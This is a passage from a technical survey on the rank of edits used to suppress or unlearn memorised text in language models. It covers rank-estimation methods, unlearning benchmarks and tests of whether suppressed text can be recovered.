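1 − 0.99ᴷ

If each direction has its own gate, and each gate independently fires by mistake on 1% of non-memorised inputs, the chance that at least one gate fires by mistake on such an input is 1% at rank 1, 4.9% at rank 5 and 39.5% at rank 50. With 50 directions the edit is hardly selective, even though each gate looks accurate on its own.

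Even at the smaller rates, if errors are also independent from token to token, a stretch of 40 ordinary tokens has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at rank 1 and an 87% chance at rank 5. Each false alarm may also cause a substantial change, because a gate opens only where the hidden state has a large component along the probe direction.

The total rate depends heavily on the assumption that the gates open independently. It stays at 1% at any rank if all the gates open on the same tokens, and reaches 50% at rank 50 if they never overlap. A single gate for the whole edit would also keep the rate at 1%, but it would have to detect every kind of recall that the edit is meant to stop.

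Stricter thresholds can offset the growth in false openings, but the gates then miss more recalled tokens. To keep the total false-opening rate at 1% with 50 independent gates, each may open on only 0.02% of ordinary tokens. If scores on ordinary tokens follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 2.3 to 3.5 standard deviations above their average. If recalled tokens score 3 standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread, each gate then catches about 30% of them instead of 75%.

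That may still be enough to prevent exact recall, although the model could reproduce the rest of the passage after an altered token.

### What too low a rank misses

In the example, three directions provide 89% of the total gain, which is not the same as suppressing 89% of the passages. If 960 of 1,000 memorised passages depend on the three strong directions and each of the other 40 has its own weak direction, a rank-three edit could suppress all 960 and leave the model able to reproduce the other 40 word for word.

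The surviving passages are unlikely to be a random selection. Eichin and colleagues found that gradients mostly align only for repeated passages. If the directions used in recall follow the same pattern, a licence notice with thousands of copies would be among the first texts to disappear, and a phone number that occurs once would be among the last. Someone editing the model to protect privacy would want the opposite order. An average recall rate would hide this difference, so tests should report recall separately for frequent and rare passages.

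A rank can also seem too low when the edit is merely too weak. Greedy decoding still reproduces a passage unless the edit is strong enough for some wrong token to score higher than the right one. Suppose that one passage in the example needs a gain of 13, so the rank-three edit, with a gain of 12.3, fails. The editor could add 17 of the weak directions, which brings the gain to exactly 13, or keep three directions and make the edit about 5% larger. In a rank sweep at one fixed strength, this passage would appear to need 20 directions.

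### Rank sweeps in unlearning

Unlearning experiments have varied the rank, but "rank" refers to different quantities in different experiments. The deleted rank is the number of directions that an edit removes. The update rank is the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix, and raising it gives the edit more freedom. The protected rank is the number of directions that the edit must leave alone, so raising it gives the edit less freedom.

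Most of these experiments target facts or skills instead of verbatim text. TOFU, a common benchmark, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. Removing an author's birthplace from a model can leave its ability to reproduce a licence word for word unchanged, so the best ranks below may not apply to memorised sequences.

The usual way to limit the update rank is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the change has rank at most r. ReGLU adds such an adapter to seven matrices in every transformer block, and Xiao and colleagues compared ranks of 8, 16 and 32:

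| Update rank | Forget quality, TOFU | Accuracy on computer-attack questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.3 | 30.5% |
| 16 | −2.8 | 27.9% |
| 32 | −1.4 | 28.4% |

Forget quality measures how closely the edited model resembles one trained without data about the chosen authors. The scale is logarithmic, and higher scores are better. Xiao and colleagues recommend a rank of 16 or 32.

The improvement on TOFU continues up to the highest rank tested, so the sweep does not show where it would end. The apparent plateau on the other test may arise because its questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and little was left to forget after rank 16. The sweep has no reported error bars. Within this range, the choice of directions mattered more than their number, since changing β moved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and changing the rank moved it by at most 2.6.

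In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 blocks, a rank of 32 allows up to 7,168 rank-one changes across the model, and a rank of 8 allows up to 1,792. Neither is comparable to the rank of Zhang and colleagues' corrections, which change a single layer along fewer than five directions.

In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied adapter rank from 2 to 16 in a model with about 7 billion parameters. Forgetting improved with rank on all four benchmarks, while general ability stayed almost level on two and fell slightly on the other two. The researchers conclude that ranks of about 8 to 12 give most of the improvement while keeping general ability within about 1 to 1.5 points of the original model's.

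But the adapter in Recover-to-Forget does not limit the rank of the edit. The method computes gradients for the small adapter matrices, using several paraphrases of each target question. A separate network, trained on a smaller model to predict full gradients from adapter gradients, then estimates the gradient for all the weights. The edit is a step along this estimate, which can have any rank. The sweep therefore shows how much information the method needs to find a useful change, not how many directions the change needs.

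A comparison in the same paper is more relevant to update rank. With five paraphrases of each question and rank-8 adapters, edits confined to the adapters removed the target answer in 74.9% of cases on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real people. Recover-to-Forget removed it in 89.3%, and both kept about 95% of general ability. This suggests that a low update rank can make forgetting less complete. Rank may not explain the whole difference, though, because Recover-to-Forget also did better than a step along the true full gradient (84.7%), which it is supposed to approximate. That step used only one version of each question, so the paraphrases may account for much of the advantage.

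In *QR-Erase*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) vary the rank they delete. They fine-tune a model on the material to forget and record the change in each weight matrix, then do the same with material to retain. They take the main directions of the first change, remove any part that lies in the second, and subtract what is left from the original weights. To find the main directions, they compare the SVD with pivoted QR, a faster decomposition that picks out the most informative columns of a matrix one at a time.

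In Lizzo and Heck's experiments on forgetting particular speakers' recordings, results levelled off at rank 8 with the SVD and rank 10 with pivoted QR. Higher ranks changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. They report similar behaviour on TOFU and a multilingual version of it but give no figures, and their default for text is rank 4. A plateau does not necessarily reveal the dimension of the knowledge, because fine-tuning with an adapter of rank r can only produce a change of rank r or lower, which leaves no directions to delete beyond that rank.

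The number of layers edited had a much larger effect than the choice of decomposition. When Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic from Llama 3 70B, editing every layer lowered accuracy only from 99.5% to 81.3%. Editing only the layers that fine-tuning had changed more than average lowered it to 20.3%. Accuracy on a separate mathematics benchmark fell from 50.5% to about 48% in both cases. This is strange because the edit to every layer includes all the deletions of the smaller edit. If the result holds up, deletions in the other layers must have partly undone the effect, and adding directions can then weaken suppression as well as harm general ability.

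### More protection can mean more utility

Protected rank can have the opposite effect on utility from that of deleted rank, as experiments with repeated requests illustrate. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, had models forget five groups of authors or real people, one group after another. After each group, they recorded the inputs to every layer on the text just forgotten and found the main directions of those inputs, up to 256 per layer. They then projected these directions out of all later updates. If V is a matrix whose columns are the protected directions, an update becomes

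ΔW′ = ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

so it has no effect on any input that lies entirely within them. This stops later updates from restoring the earlier text, and also from pushing the model further along directions that previous deletions have already damaged.

On TOFU, the projection helped most when the model was fine-tuned to refuse the questions. After five requests, a 1-billion-parameter model had a utility of 0.465 with the projection and 0.037 without it, compared with 0.599 before unlearning. For gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text to forget, the figures were 0.461 and 0.159, but the projection slightly weakened forgetting. Extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest, fell from 0.73 to 0.07 with the projection and to 0.03 without it. With negative preference optimisation, a gentler objective, the projection improved both final utility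 (0.532 instead of 0.496) and forgetting (an extraction strength of 0.05 instead of 0.08).

Belieni and colleagues report that raising the limit on protected directions improved utility while hardly changing extraction strength. A larger protected subspace leaves fewer directions for the next update, so this result, like the finding that small corrections can do less harm, supports confining an edit to fewer directions.

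If each request protects 256 new directions, a layer with 2,048 inputs could have none left to edit after eight requests. The experiments stopped at five requests, used models with up to 3 billion parameters, and ran each condition only once. The protected directions come from text already removed from the model, whereas ReGLU protects directions of text the model should retain.

ReGLU protects 128 directions per matrix with a training penalty, which discourages updates from entering those directions but doesn't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues report that the penalty raised a measure of separation from 0.82 to 0.87, where 1 would mean complete separation. They define the measure as one minus the average squared cosine between pairs of update and protected directions. With 128 orthogonal protected directions, that average could not exceed 1/128, so their figures probably use the sum over protected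 directions instead. If so, about 13% of the squared length of a typical update direction still lay in the protected subspace, compared with 18% without the penalty.

### Rank and memorisation during fine-tuning

The rank of the weight change that stored a passage is normally unknown, but fine-tuning with an adapter limits it in advance. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on about 2,900 short medical reports of drug side effects, with adapters on its attention matrices. He then tested whether he could use the model's probabilities to tell these reports from similar ones it had not seen. The score is the chance that the test rates a random training report as more likely to be training data than a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

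Even very low-rank adapters left detectable traces, and the choice of matrix affected the score more than a fourfold increase in rank. With adapters only on the value matrices, which determine what information each position passes on, the score was 0.80 at rank 1, 0.82 at rank 2 and 0.83 at rank 4. With adapters only on the query matrices, which help determine where attention goes, it rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

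When Savine adapted all four attention matrices in each layer, the score stopped improving at a rank of about 50. His preferred explanation was that useful weight changes have low rank. He rejected the alternative that the adapter had more capacity than the data required, because its 52 million parameters were far fewer than the 558 million numbers needed to represent the training tokens as vectors.

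The comparison with token vectors greatly exaggerates how much the adapter had to store. The reports contain about 110,000 tokens, or some 550,000 bits even at 5 bits per token. At 1 bit per parameter, 52 million parameters could store about a hundred times as much. Spare capacity is therefore a likely reason for the plateau. Limited training is another, if the model saw each report only a few times, as it did in the three-epoch runs at low rank. Either way, the plateau near rank 50 does not show that memorised text occupies 50 dimensions. It also concerns detection of training data, not verbatim recall.

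Savine also tested whether the model would complete a medical report exactly after training with rank-one adapters on the attention output matrices and 16 copies of the report in the data. Given the first half, the model reproduced all of the second half with almost greedy sampling, but only about 20% of it with more random sampling. So a rank-one change in each of 32 layers can be enough to add one memorised sentence to a model that already knows medical English. Measuring how the required rank grows with the number of sentences would require the same test on hundreds or thousands of them at once.

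## How the rank is estimated

One can choose a rank by calculating it from the singular values, estimating which of them are larger than noise would produce, or trying several ranks and measuring recall and utility at each. For the example spectrum of 10, 6, 4 and forty 1s, common formulas give ranks from 2 to 31.

### Summaries of the spectrum

Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values in descending order. Their squares add up to 192 in the example, and this sum is the energy of the matrix. Four common summaries give these results:

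| Summary | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.9 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 3.2 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 31 |
| 90% of energy | smallest k with σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.9 Σσᵢ² | 24 |

The first three measures all give k for a matrix with k equal singular values and no others. They disagree on uneven spectra because they give small singular values different weights. Stable rank divides the total energy by that of the strongest direction, so the forty singular values of 1 hardly affect it. The participation ratio is the reciprocal of the probability that two directions are the same when each is picked independently with probability proportional to its energy. In this example that probability is 31%, so the participation ratio is 1/0.31.

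Roy and Vetterli proposed the entropy formula for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). It gives a much larger number here mainly because it doesn't square the singular values. The forty 1s make up two thirds of the sum of the singular values but only 21% of the energy. With squared values, the same formula gives 7.1. Roy and Vetterli note that other norms would preserve most of the formula's properties, so a reported effective rank means little without the formula used to calculate it.

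*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) proves that, for any matrix, stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy-based effective rank. The paper also reports that fine-tuning adapters with a configured rank of 896 had an entropy-based effective rank of 361. A sweep over configured rank can therefore overstate how many directions an edit uses.

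Some of these measures are very sensitive to large numbers of small singular values. Suppose the example matrix is 2,560 wide and its other 2,517 singular values are 0.1 instead of zero. They add only 25 to the energy, but they raise the entropy-based effective rank from 31 to about 1,760 and the number of directions needed for 90% of the energy from 24 to 389. Stable rank rises only from 1.9 to 2.2, and the participation ratio from 3.2 to 4.1.

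A summary of this kind doesn't separate signal from noise. In *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) stresses that effective dimension describes how evenly data vary overall and that adding noise increases it. It doesn't measure the number of components worth keeping. His example is an ellipsoid with an effective dimension of exactly 2, although it extends along all three axes and looks nothing like a flat disc.

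Balzano and colleagues explain that the top k singular components give the best rank-k approximation to a matrix, and that the squared error is the energy of the components left out. A 90% energy threshold therefore allows a squared error of up to 10% of the total energy. On the gain curve for edits of fixed size, the share of the maximum gain is the square root of the energy share, so 90% of the energy gives about 95% of the maximum gain.

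But there is no mathematical reason to choose 90% over another figure. In the example, it takes three directions to reach 79% of the energy, five to reach 80%, 24 to reach 90% and 34 to reach 95%. Del Giudice says such thresholds are often arbitrary. The K-FAC edit has the same problem, since it keeps pairs until they reach a chosen share of the curvature.

### Comparing the spectrum with noise

Pure noise also produces large singular values. The Marchenko–Pastur law says how large. If n independent samples have variance 1 in each of d directions, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix spread out up to an edge at approximately

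(1 + √(d/n))²

For d = 2,560 dimensions and n = 40,000 samples, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is expected to be about 1.57, even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. An eigenvalue of 1.4 would therefore be no evidence of a special direction.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, study a related problem, estimating a low-rank matrix after independent noise of standard deviation s has been added to each entry. For an n × n matrix, the singular values of the noise reach about 2√n·s. They show that the best threshold is higher, at 2.31√n·s, because a direction can belong to the low-rank matrix and still be estimated too poorly to be worth keeping.

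To see where this number comes from, choose units in which √n·s = 1. A true singular value x greater than 1 shows up in the noisy matrix as y = x + 1/x, approximately. The estimated directions on the left and right each have a squared overlap of 1 − 1/x² with the true ones. Leaving the piece out causes a squared error of x², while keeping it causes an error of

x² + y² − 2xy(1 − 1/x²)

Keeping a singular component gives a smaller error than dropping it if its observed singular value y is less than 2x(1 − 1/x²), where x is the true singular value. Since y = x + 1/x, this holds when x > √3, which means y is above 4/√3, or about 2.31.

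Gavish and Donoho illustrate this with a 100 × 100 matrix whose true singular values are 2.5 and 1.7 in these units. The observed values are about 2.9 and 2.29, both above the noise edge of 2, but the cutoff keeps only the first. They prove that, for large matrices, this cutoff never gives a worse reconstruction than keeping the true number of directions, so the best number to keep can be smaller than the true number.

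When the noise level is unknown, as it usually is, the cutoff for a square matrix is 2.858 times the median singular value. The median of the example's 43 values is 1, so the cutoff is 2.858 and keeps three directions. However, the result depends on which zeros and near-zeros count as part of the matrix. If the tail of 2,517 values at 0.1 is included, the median falls to 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.29, and the rule keeps all 43 directions.

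The flat tail in the example is also unrealistic. Noise with a median singular value of 1 would produce values spread between about 0 and 2.5. Forty equal values would more likely indicate forty real directions of the same strength. The example keeps three directions to illustrate the arithmetic, and three is not a sound estimate of the rank.

Many people instead plot the singular values and cut at the "elbow", where the values stop falling steeply. Gavish and Donoho note that this approximates a cut at the noise edge. In the example, the largest relative drop is from 4 to 1, which again gives a rank of three. A clear gap also helps when estimating the subspace. Lizzo and Heck argue that the error of their QR method depends on the ratio of the first discarded singular value to the last one kept. In the example, that ratio is 0.25 for a cut after three directions and 1 for a cut anywhere within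 the flat tail.

To count signal directions rather than reconstruct a matrix, one can test the directions one at a time. The method of Kritchman and Nadler (2008) tests at each step whether the k-th largest eigenvalue is too large to have come from noise.

Parallel analysis compares each singular value with the one in the same position for data with no real structure, so it needs no formula for noise. It keeps the leading values that are clearly larger. Del Giudice lists it among the best-performing methods for choosing how many components to keep. For memorised text, an editor can get the comparison values by shuffling the labels "memorised" and "ordinary" among the hidden states and recomputing the spectrum, many times over. If the three largest values after shuffling were usually below 5, 4.5 and 4.2, parallel analysis would keep the example's 10 and 6 but reject the 4.

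### Where the noise assumptions fail

Treating tokens from the same passage as independent can set the noise threshold far too low. In the worst case considered earlier, 40,000 hidden states from 1,000 passages amount to only 1,000 independent samples, and the noise edge is at 6.76 instead of 1.57. A threshold of 1.57 would then accept about 650 directions of pure noise.

Shuffled labels have the same problem if each token is shuffled separately. If half the variance along some direction is common to all tokens in a passage, the average over 1,000 passages varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.023, but token-by-token shuffling would give an estimate of 0.005. Shuffling the labels of whole passages avoids this. If the labels differ within a passage, shuffling them only within that passage has a similar effect.

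Unequal variance also causes false positives. If ordinary text has a variance of 4 along 100 directions and 1 along all the others, a threshold of 1.57 would count all 100 as signal, even if none were related to recall. Shuffling the labels works better because the shuffled data have the same uneven variance. Whitening can also correct for it if there is enough ordinary text to estimate the variance well.

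Gavish and Donoho assume that the true rank stays fixed as the matrix grows. This assumption suits a single recall signal better than stored content, because the theory of associative memories suggests that the rank needed to store text can grow in proportion to the model's width.

### Which matrix to decompose

There is no single spectrum of memorisation. One could decompose the hidden states, the weights or a matrix that combines hidden states with their effect on recall. Zhang and colleagues use the last kind. They first compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the memorised text. A position is "high-signal" if the model gives the actual next token a higher probability than the reference does. They then add up, over these positions,

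M = Σ h gᵀ

where h is the hidden state and g is the gradient of the average log-probability of the correct tokens with respect to it. Each piece of the SVD of M supplies one probe direction, for detecting recall, and one steer direction, for suppressing it. A large singular value means that hidden states respond strongly along the probe direction at positions where moving against the steer direction would make the correct token less likely.

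Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, between 47% and 94% of positions were labelled high-signal, but the top 10% of positions accounted for 30–89% of the total positive signal. A matrix built from only the strongest positions could therefore have a different spectrum.

Zhang and colleagues whiten M before decomposing it, which changes the spectrum further. They compute C = Σ_lo + γI, where Σ_lo measures the average squared size of hidden states in each direction at low-signal positions and γ is a small constant for numerical stability. They then factor C as LLᵀ and decompose L⁻¹M, which reduces the weight of directions in which ordinary text produces large hidden states.

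Suppose that M has the example spectrum, and that ordinary hidden states have typical sizes of 10, 2 and 1 along the first three probe directions and 0.5 along each of the other forty. With γ = 0, whitening divides each singular value by the corresponding size. The 10 becomes 1, the 6 becomes 3, the 4 stays at 4, and each of the 1s becomes 2. The strongest direction is now the weakest, and every estimate of the rank changes:

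| | Before whitening | After whitening, γ = 0 | After whitening, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 35.4 | 16.3 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 31 | 42 | 41 |
| 90% of energy | 24 | 38 | 37 |
| Kept by median cutoff | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Whitening can also lower the estimates if ordinary text uses the forty weak directions heavily. The stability constant γ affects the estimates too when it is comparable to the variance along those directions.

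Zhang and colleagues prove that the top K singular pairs of the whitened matrix are the best K probe and steer directions for a linear approximation to their problem. The value of that solution is the sum of the top K singular values, which cannot fall as K grows, so the theorem gives no way to choose K.

The main experiments don't all use this matrix. The results for TinyMem, a set of small models trained to test memorisation methods, come from whitened directions. The results for the Pythia models come from decomposing the difference between the high-signal and low-signal matrices without whitening. Both sets of experiments use a single direction.

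### Choosing the rank by what the edit does

Because the spectrum of a matrix doesn't directly measure recall or utility, researchers can test edits of several ranks. They measure recall on held-out memorised text and utility on ordinary text, then choose the smallest rank after which the results stop improving.

This still requires choosing a tolerance for how far the result may fall below the best one. On the earlier gain curve for the example spectrum, three directions come within 15% of the maximum gain, seven within 10%, and 25 within 5%. An editor who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can justify almost any of these ranks.

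A behavioural test can show that an edit needs fewer directions than an energy rule would keep. In Lizzo and Heck's speech experiments, adding directions continued to reduce the error in reconstructing the weight change even after forgetting had levelled off.

Detection accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring recall of memorised text. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe with eight directions distinguished memorised sequences from others better than one with four. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.783 to 0.811 in one model and from 0.899 to 0.929 in another. But they preferred ranks below five when they measured the effects of the edit.

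Evidence from other concepts supports measuring the edit directly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with directions for changing them, while holding the side effect of steering fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between the average activations for the two classes.

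*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes also pick up directions with little effect on the model's output. Restricting a probe to the directions with the most downstream effect improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Its median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If recall behaves the same way, a subspace whose rank is chosen by detection will include directions that are unnecessary for the edit.

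### A fair rank sweep

Each direction added to a projection makes the edit larger, so a sweep over ranks isolates the effect of rank only if the size of the edit is controlled. One way is to scale every edit so that it changes ordinary hidden states by the same average squared amount. Another is to vary the strength of the edit at each rank and compare the model's utility at settings where recall of the memorised text is equal.

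Gated edits of different ranks also need to affect the same share of tokens to be comparable. In the whitened method of Zhang and colleagues, each direction has its own gate, which opens on about 10% of tokens in many of their experiments. At that rate, five independent gates would affect 41% of tokens and ten would affect 65%.

Zhang and colleagues compared two types of gate on Pythia-2.8B. One opens as soon as a single position exceeds the threshold, and the other opens only from the second consecutive position above it. At the same threshold, the single-position gate reduced recall more, by 52.3 percentage points compared with 49.0, but it also opened on a larger share of tokens. When they raised its threshold so that both gates opened equally often, its reduction fell to 45.4 points, less than the other gate's. Both gates then made about 3.3% of correctly predicted tokens wrong. A rank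 sweep that does not match the share of tokens affected could be misleading in the same way.

Random subspaces of the same rank are a useful control, provided the control edit changes hidden states as much as the real edit does, and at as many tokens. Deleting a random direction does almost nothing, because in 2,560 dimensions it contains on average only 1/2,560 of a hidden state's squared length. If the matched control suppresses recall equally well, recall is fragile and the chosen directions have no special role.

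As a further control, Zhang and colleagues built the edit in the usual way but from random labels, using TinyMem models. Among models where a trigger phrase sets off the memorised text, a mathematics model had a recall rate of 99.4% before editing and a language model had 100%. Edits fitted to randomly chosen positions reduced these rates to 21.4% and 31.2%, while edits fitted to high-signal positions reduced both to zero. The labels clearly helped, but much of the suppression did not depend on them. These figures come from separate sets of results that may not match exactly, since in another setting recall was higher after the random-label edit than the main results report for the unedited model.

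The memorised text used to build the edit should come from different source documents than the text used to test it. Otherwise passages from the same licence could end up in both sets, and an edit specific to that licence would appear to generalise. The final result should be measured on a third set of documents, because the rank that scores best on the test set will look slightly better there than it really is.

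Small test sets make it hard to find the plateau. In one experiment on Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues fitted directions to 70% of a pool of 505 memorised sequences and tested on the other 30%. Across three such splits, the edited model still reproduced an average of 9.65% of the held-out sequences. With about 150 test sequences, the standard error of this rate is roughly 2.4 percentage points for a single split, so a difference of one or two points between ranks could easily be chance. Testing every rank on the same sequences would make the comparison more precise. Zhang and colleagues estimate errors by resampling whole sequences instead of single tokens.

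Finally, fitting to different samples should produce the same directions. Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.999 for the probe and 0.943 for the steer across resampled subsets of the training data. Subsets that share many sequences will agree partly because of the overlap, so a stricter test is to compare directions fitted to two halves of the data that have no documents in common.

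With more than one direction, it is better to compare whole subspaces than individual vectors. When two directions have equal singular values, a new sample can return any rotated pair of directions in the same plane, even if the plane itself is perfectly stable. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases of two K-dimensional subspaces, a suitable measure is

similarity = (sum of the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂) / K

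The overlap score is 1 if the two subspaces are identical, and would be about 0.04 for two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 2,560-dimensional space. A high score doesn't show that the subspace is used to recall memorised text, because a direction that represents legal language would also appear in both subspaces.

### How published removal methods choose

Removal methods usually choose the rank by its effect on the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues preferred ranks below five after comparing curves of utility against the reduction in recall, and they regard the result as consistent with a low-dimensional subspace for memorisation. Comparing whole curves is better than comparing ranks at one strength, but they don't describe matching the share of tokens affected across ranks or testing random subspaces of equal rank. The advantage of low ranks could therefore come partly from having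 fewer gates.

Lizzo and Heck choose the rank at which forgetting and retention level off. They use the same default rank for text as in UNLEARN, their earlier SVD method. Merullo and colleagues set a share of curvature to keep, which they chose by testing how well each setting suppressed recall.

Zhang and colleagues give no spectral or noise-based rule for the rank. Lizzo and Heck come closer to a comparison by plotting reconstruction error alongside forgetting, but they don't test their choice of rank against a noise cutoff or parallel analysis. If a method already computes an SVD, this test would take little extra work, since each rule's rank could be calculated from the same singular values and then compared with the best rank in a matched sweep.

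## Whether the text has been removed or only suppressed

An edit suppresses a passage if the model no longer produces it under the prompts tested, and removes it if nobody can recover it from the model by any means. Testing can never confirm removal, because there is always another prompt to try. The best available evidence for removal comes from comparing the edited model with one that never trained on the passage. Removal becomes more plausible if the two models still behave alike under harder and harder tests.

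*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes three levels of testing. The easiest repeats the original test questions. A harder one asks for the same information in another form, such as a paraphrase or a translation. The hardest is an attempt to recover the information, which can include further training. The paper adds that no such test can certify deletion. Almost all the rank comparisons in earlier sections use the easiest level.

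### How much a low-rank edit can delete

Editing hidden states deletes nothing from the weights, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Anyone who has the model can run it without the edit, and it will reproduce the memorised text as before.

Even the edited hidden state may have lost nothing. The rank-one edit h′ = h − β(u·h)v is reversible unless β(u·v) is exactly 1:

h = h′ + β(u·h′)v / (1 − β(u·v))

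Suppose an edit changes the hidden state h to h′ = h − β(u·h)v. If β = 3 and u·v = 0.5, adding −6(u·h′)v to h′ restores h. A projection can't be reversed, but it loses only one of the 2,560 numbers needed to specify the state. Such edits stop recitation because the later layers were trained on unedited states, and further training could adapt them to the edited ones.

An edit to the weights can delete information, but its rank limits how much. If ΔW is the change to a matrix, anyone who knew ΔW could rebuild the original model from the edited one. Therefore

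information left ≥ information before the edit − information in ΔW

A rank-five change to a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix holds at most 409,600 bits, by the earlier count of 16 bits per number. Ten thousand 40-token suffixes contain about 1.2 million bits, at the earlier estimate of 3 bits per token. The edit can therefore destroy at most about a third of that information, or less than a tenth if each number holds only 3.6 bits. It could still stop all 10,000 recitations by blocking a signal that the passages share. This bound gives a minimum rank for removal, but an edit of higher rank may still not remove the text, because most of what the edit deletes may be unrelated to the passages.

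### Changing the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested three ways of stopping GPT-Neo 125M from continuing a 50-token prompt with the 50 tokens it had memorised. These were gradient ascent, neuron pruning and sparse fine-tuning, which changes only a small share of the weights. For each passage they wrote about 1,000 altered prompts. Some began later in the passage or ran up to 20 tokens further into it, and others replaced a word with a similar one. Merullo and colleagues later ran the shifted-position test on edited OLMo-2 models. The table gives the average number of tokens that matched the memorised text:

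| Edit | Model | Original prompt | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | GPT-Neo 125M | 19 | 35 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | GPT-Neo 125M | 23 | 36 |
| Neuron pruning | GPT-Neo 125M | 4 | 14 |
| K-FAC edit | OLMo-2 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| BalancedSubnet | OLMo-2 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| SVD edit | OLMo-2 | 6.3 | 12.8 |

Replacing words had a slightly smaller effect in GPT-Neo, with averages of 31, 34 and 11 tokens. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the altered prompts raised the share of passages the model reproduced in full from 22% to 56%.

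Some increase is inevitable, because Huang and colleagues compared one original prompt with the best of about 1,000 altered ones. If each altered prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 63% of passages. But a model is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens correctly by chance, so a full match under any prompt is strong evidence that it still contains the text. Neuron pruning did better on this test, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text in response to altered prompts, which suggests damage to the model as much as forgetting.

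Merullo and colleagues consider their edits more robust than the older ones because the match grew by only 5 to 7 tokens instead of 13 to 16. But the match roughly doubled in all three cases, and its proportional growth was slightly larger after their edits. Better evidence of robustness is that few passages can have been recovered in full. For the K-FAC edit, matches under shifted prompts averaged 13.3 tokens, with a reported spread of 9.3. If that spread is a standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most 7% of passages reached the full 48 tokens. The limit is 6% for the SVD edit and 12% for BalancedSubnet.

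Zhang and colleagues tested different prompt wordings on Qwen2.5-7B, which they had fine-tuned on maths problems mixed with 100 fictional customer records. With three copies of each record in the training data, the unedited model reproduced 77–79% of the records in full, depending on the wording. Their strongest edit reduced this to at most 1% for every wording, but also cut accuracy on maths problems from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the same edit left 84% of the records fully extractable, along with every email address. This contradicts the expectation, based on aligned gradients, that frequently repeated text would be the easiest to suppress. Repetition may make the correct tokens so probable that the edit cannot change which token is most probable.

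Exact matching also misses close copies. In a test on Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues' edit reduced exact copies from 46% to 9% of sequences, but near-copies only from 42% to 34%. In another test at a weak setting, exact copies fell from 54% to 25% of outputs, while outputs similar in meaning but not identical rose from 31% to 36%. Some exact copies had presumably become near-copies, which may not help an author who objects to the use of a book.

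Facts can also reappear when the question changes. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of a question, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. This raised measured recall by up to 43% in edited models, but also by 31% in the unedited model, which means much of the increase comes from asking more often.

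Lizzo and Heck tested UNLEARN, their low-rank weight edit, across languages. They used it in English to remove facts about fictional authors from Llama 3, then compared the model's answers with those of a model that had never learned the facts, counting a p-value above 0.1 as forgetting. The edited model passed in English (0.257), Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed in Hindi script (0.0396). After an edit in Hindi script, it passed in that script but failed in English, Spanish and Italian.

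A low p-value shows only that the two models answer differently, which does not prove that the facts are still accessible. For example, gradient ascent gave a p-value of about 10⁻²² in the same experiments, but it also reduced utility to zero. The English edit reduced utility by 31% in Hindi script but by only 3% in English, so damage to the model's Hindi could explain the failure. Deleting different parts of the weight change gives clearer evidence. Deleting the part shared by the languages caused forgetting in all of them, whereas deleting a part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

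### Return after further training

Suppressed text can return when someone trains the edited model again, even on data that does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on text about a novel's characters brought back forgotten passages of the novel. The paper proposes similar syntax as the main cause of such cases and finds that shared topic, which earlier researchers had considered the cause, plays a limited role. If that is right, training on new software licences could bring back suppressed ones.

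*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines how further training can undo an erasure in networks whose neurons encode logical clauses. After erasing one clause, the researchers trained the network on unrelated clauses and measured how the weights moved. Almost all of the movement was parallel to the change made by the erasure, so the new training was largely undoing it. A low-rank edit might be especially easy to undo, because a second edit of the same rank can always reverse it.

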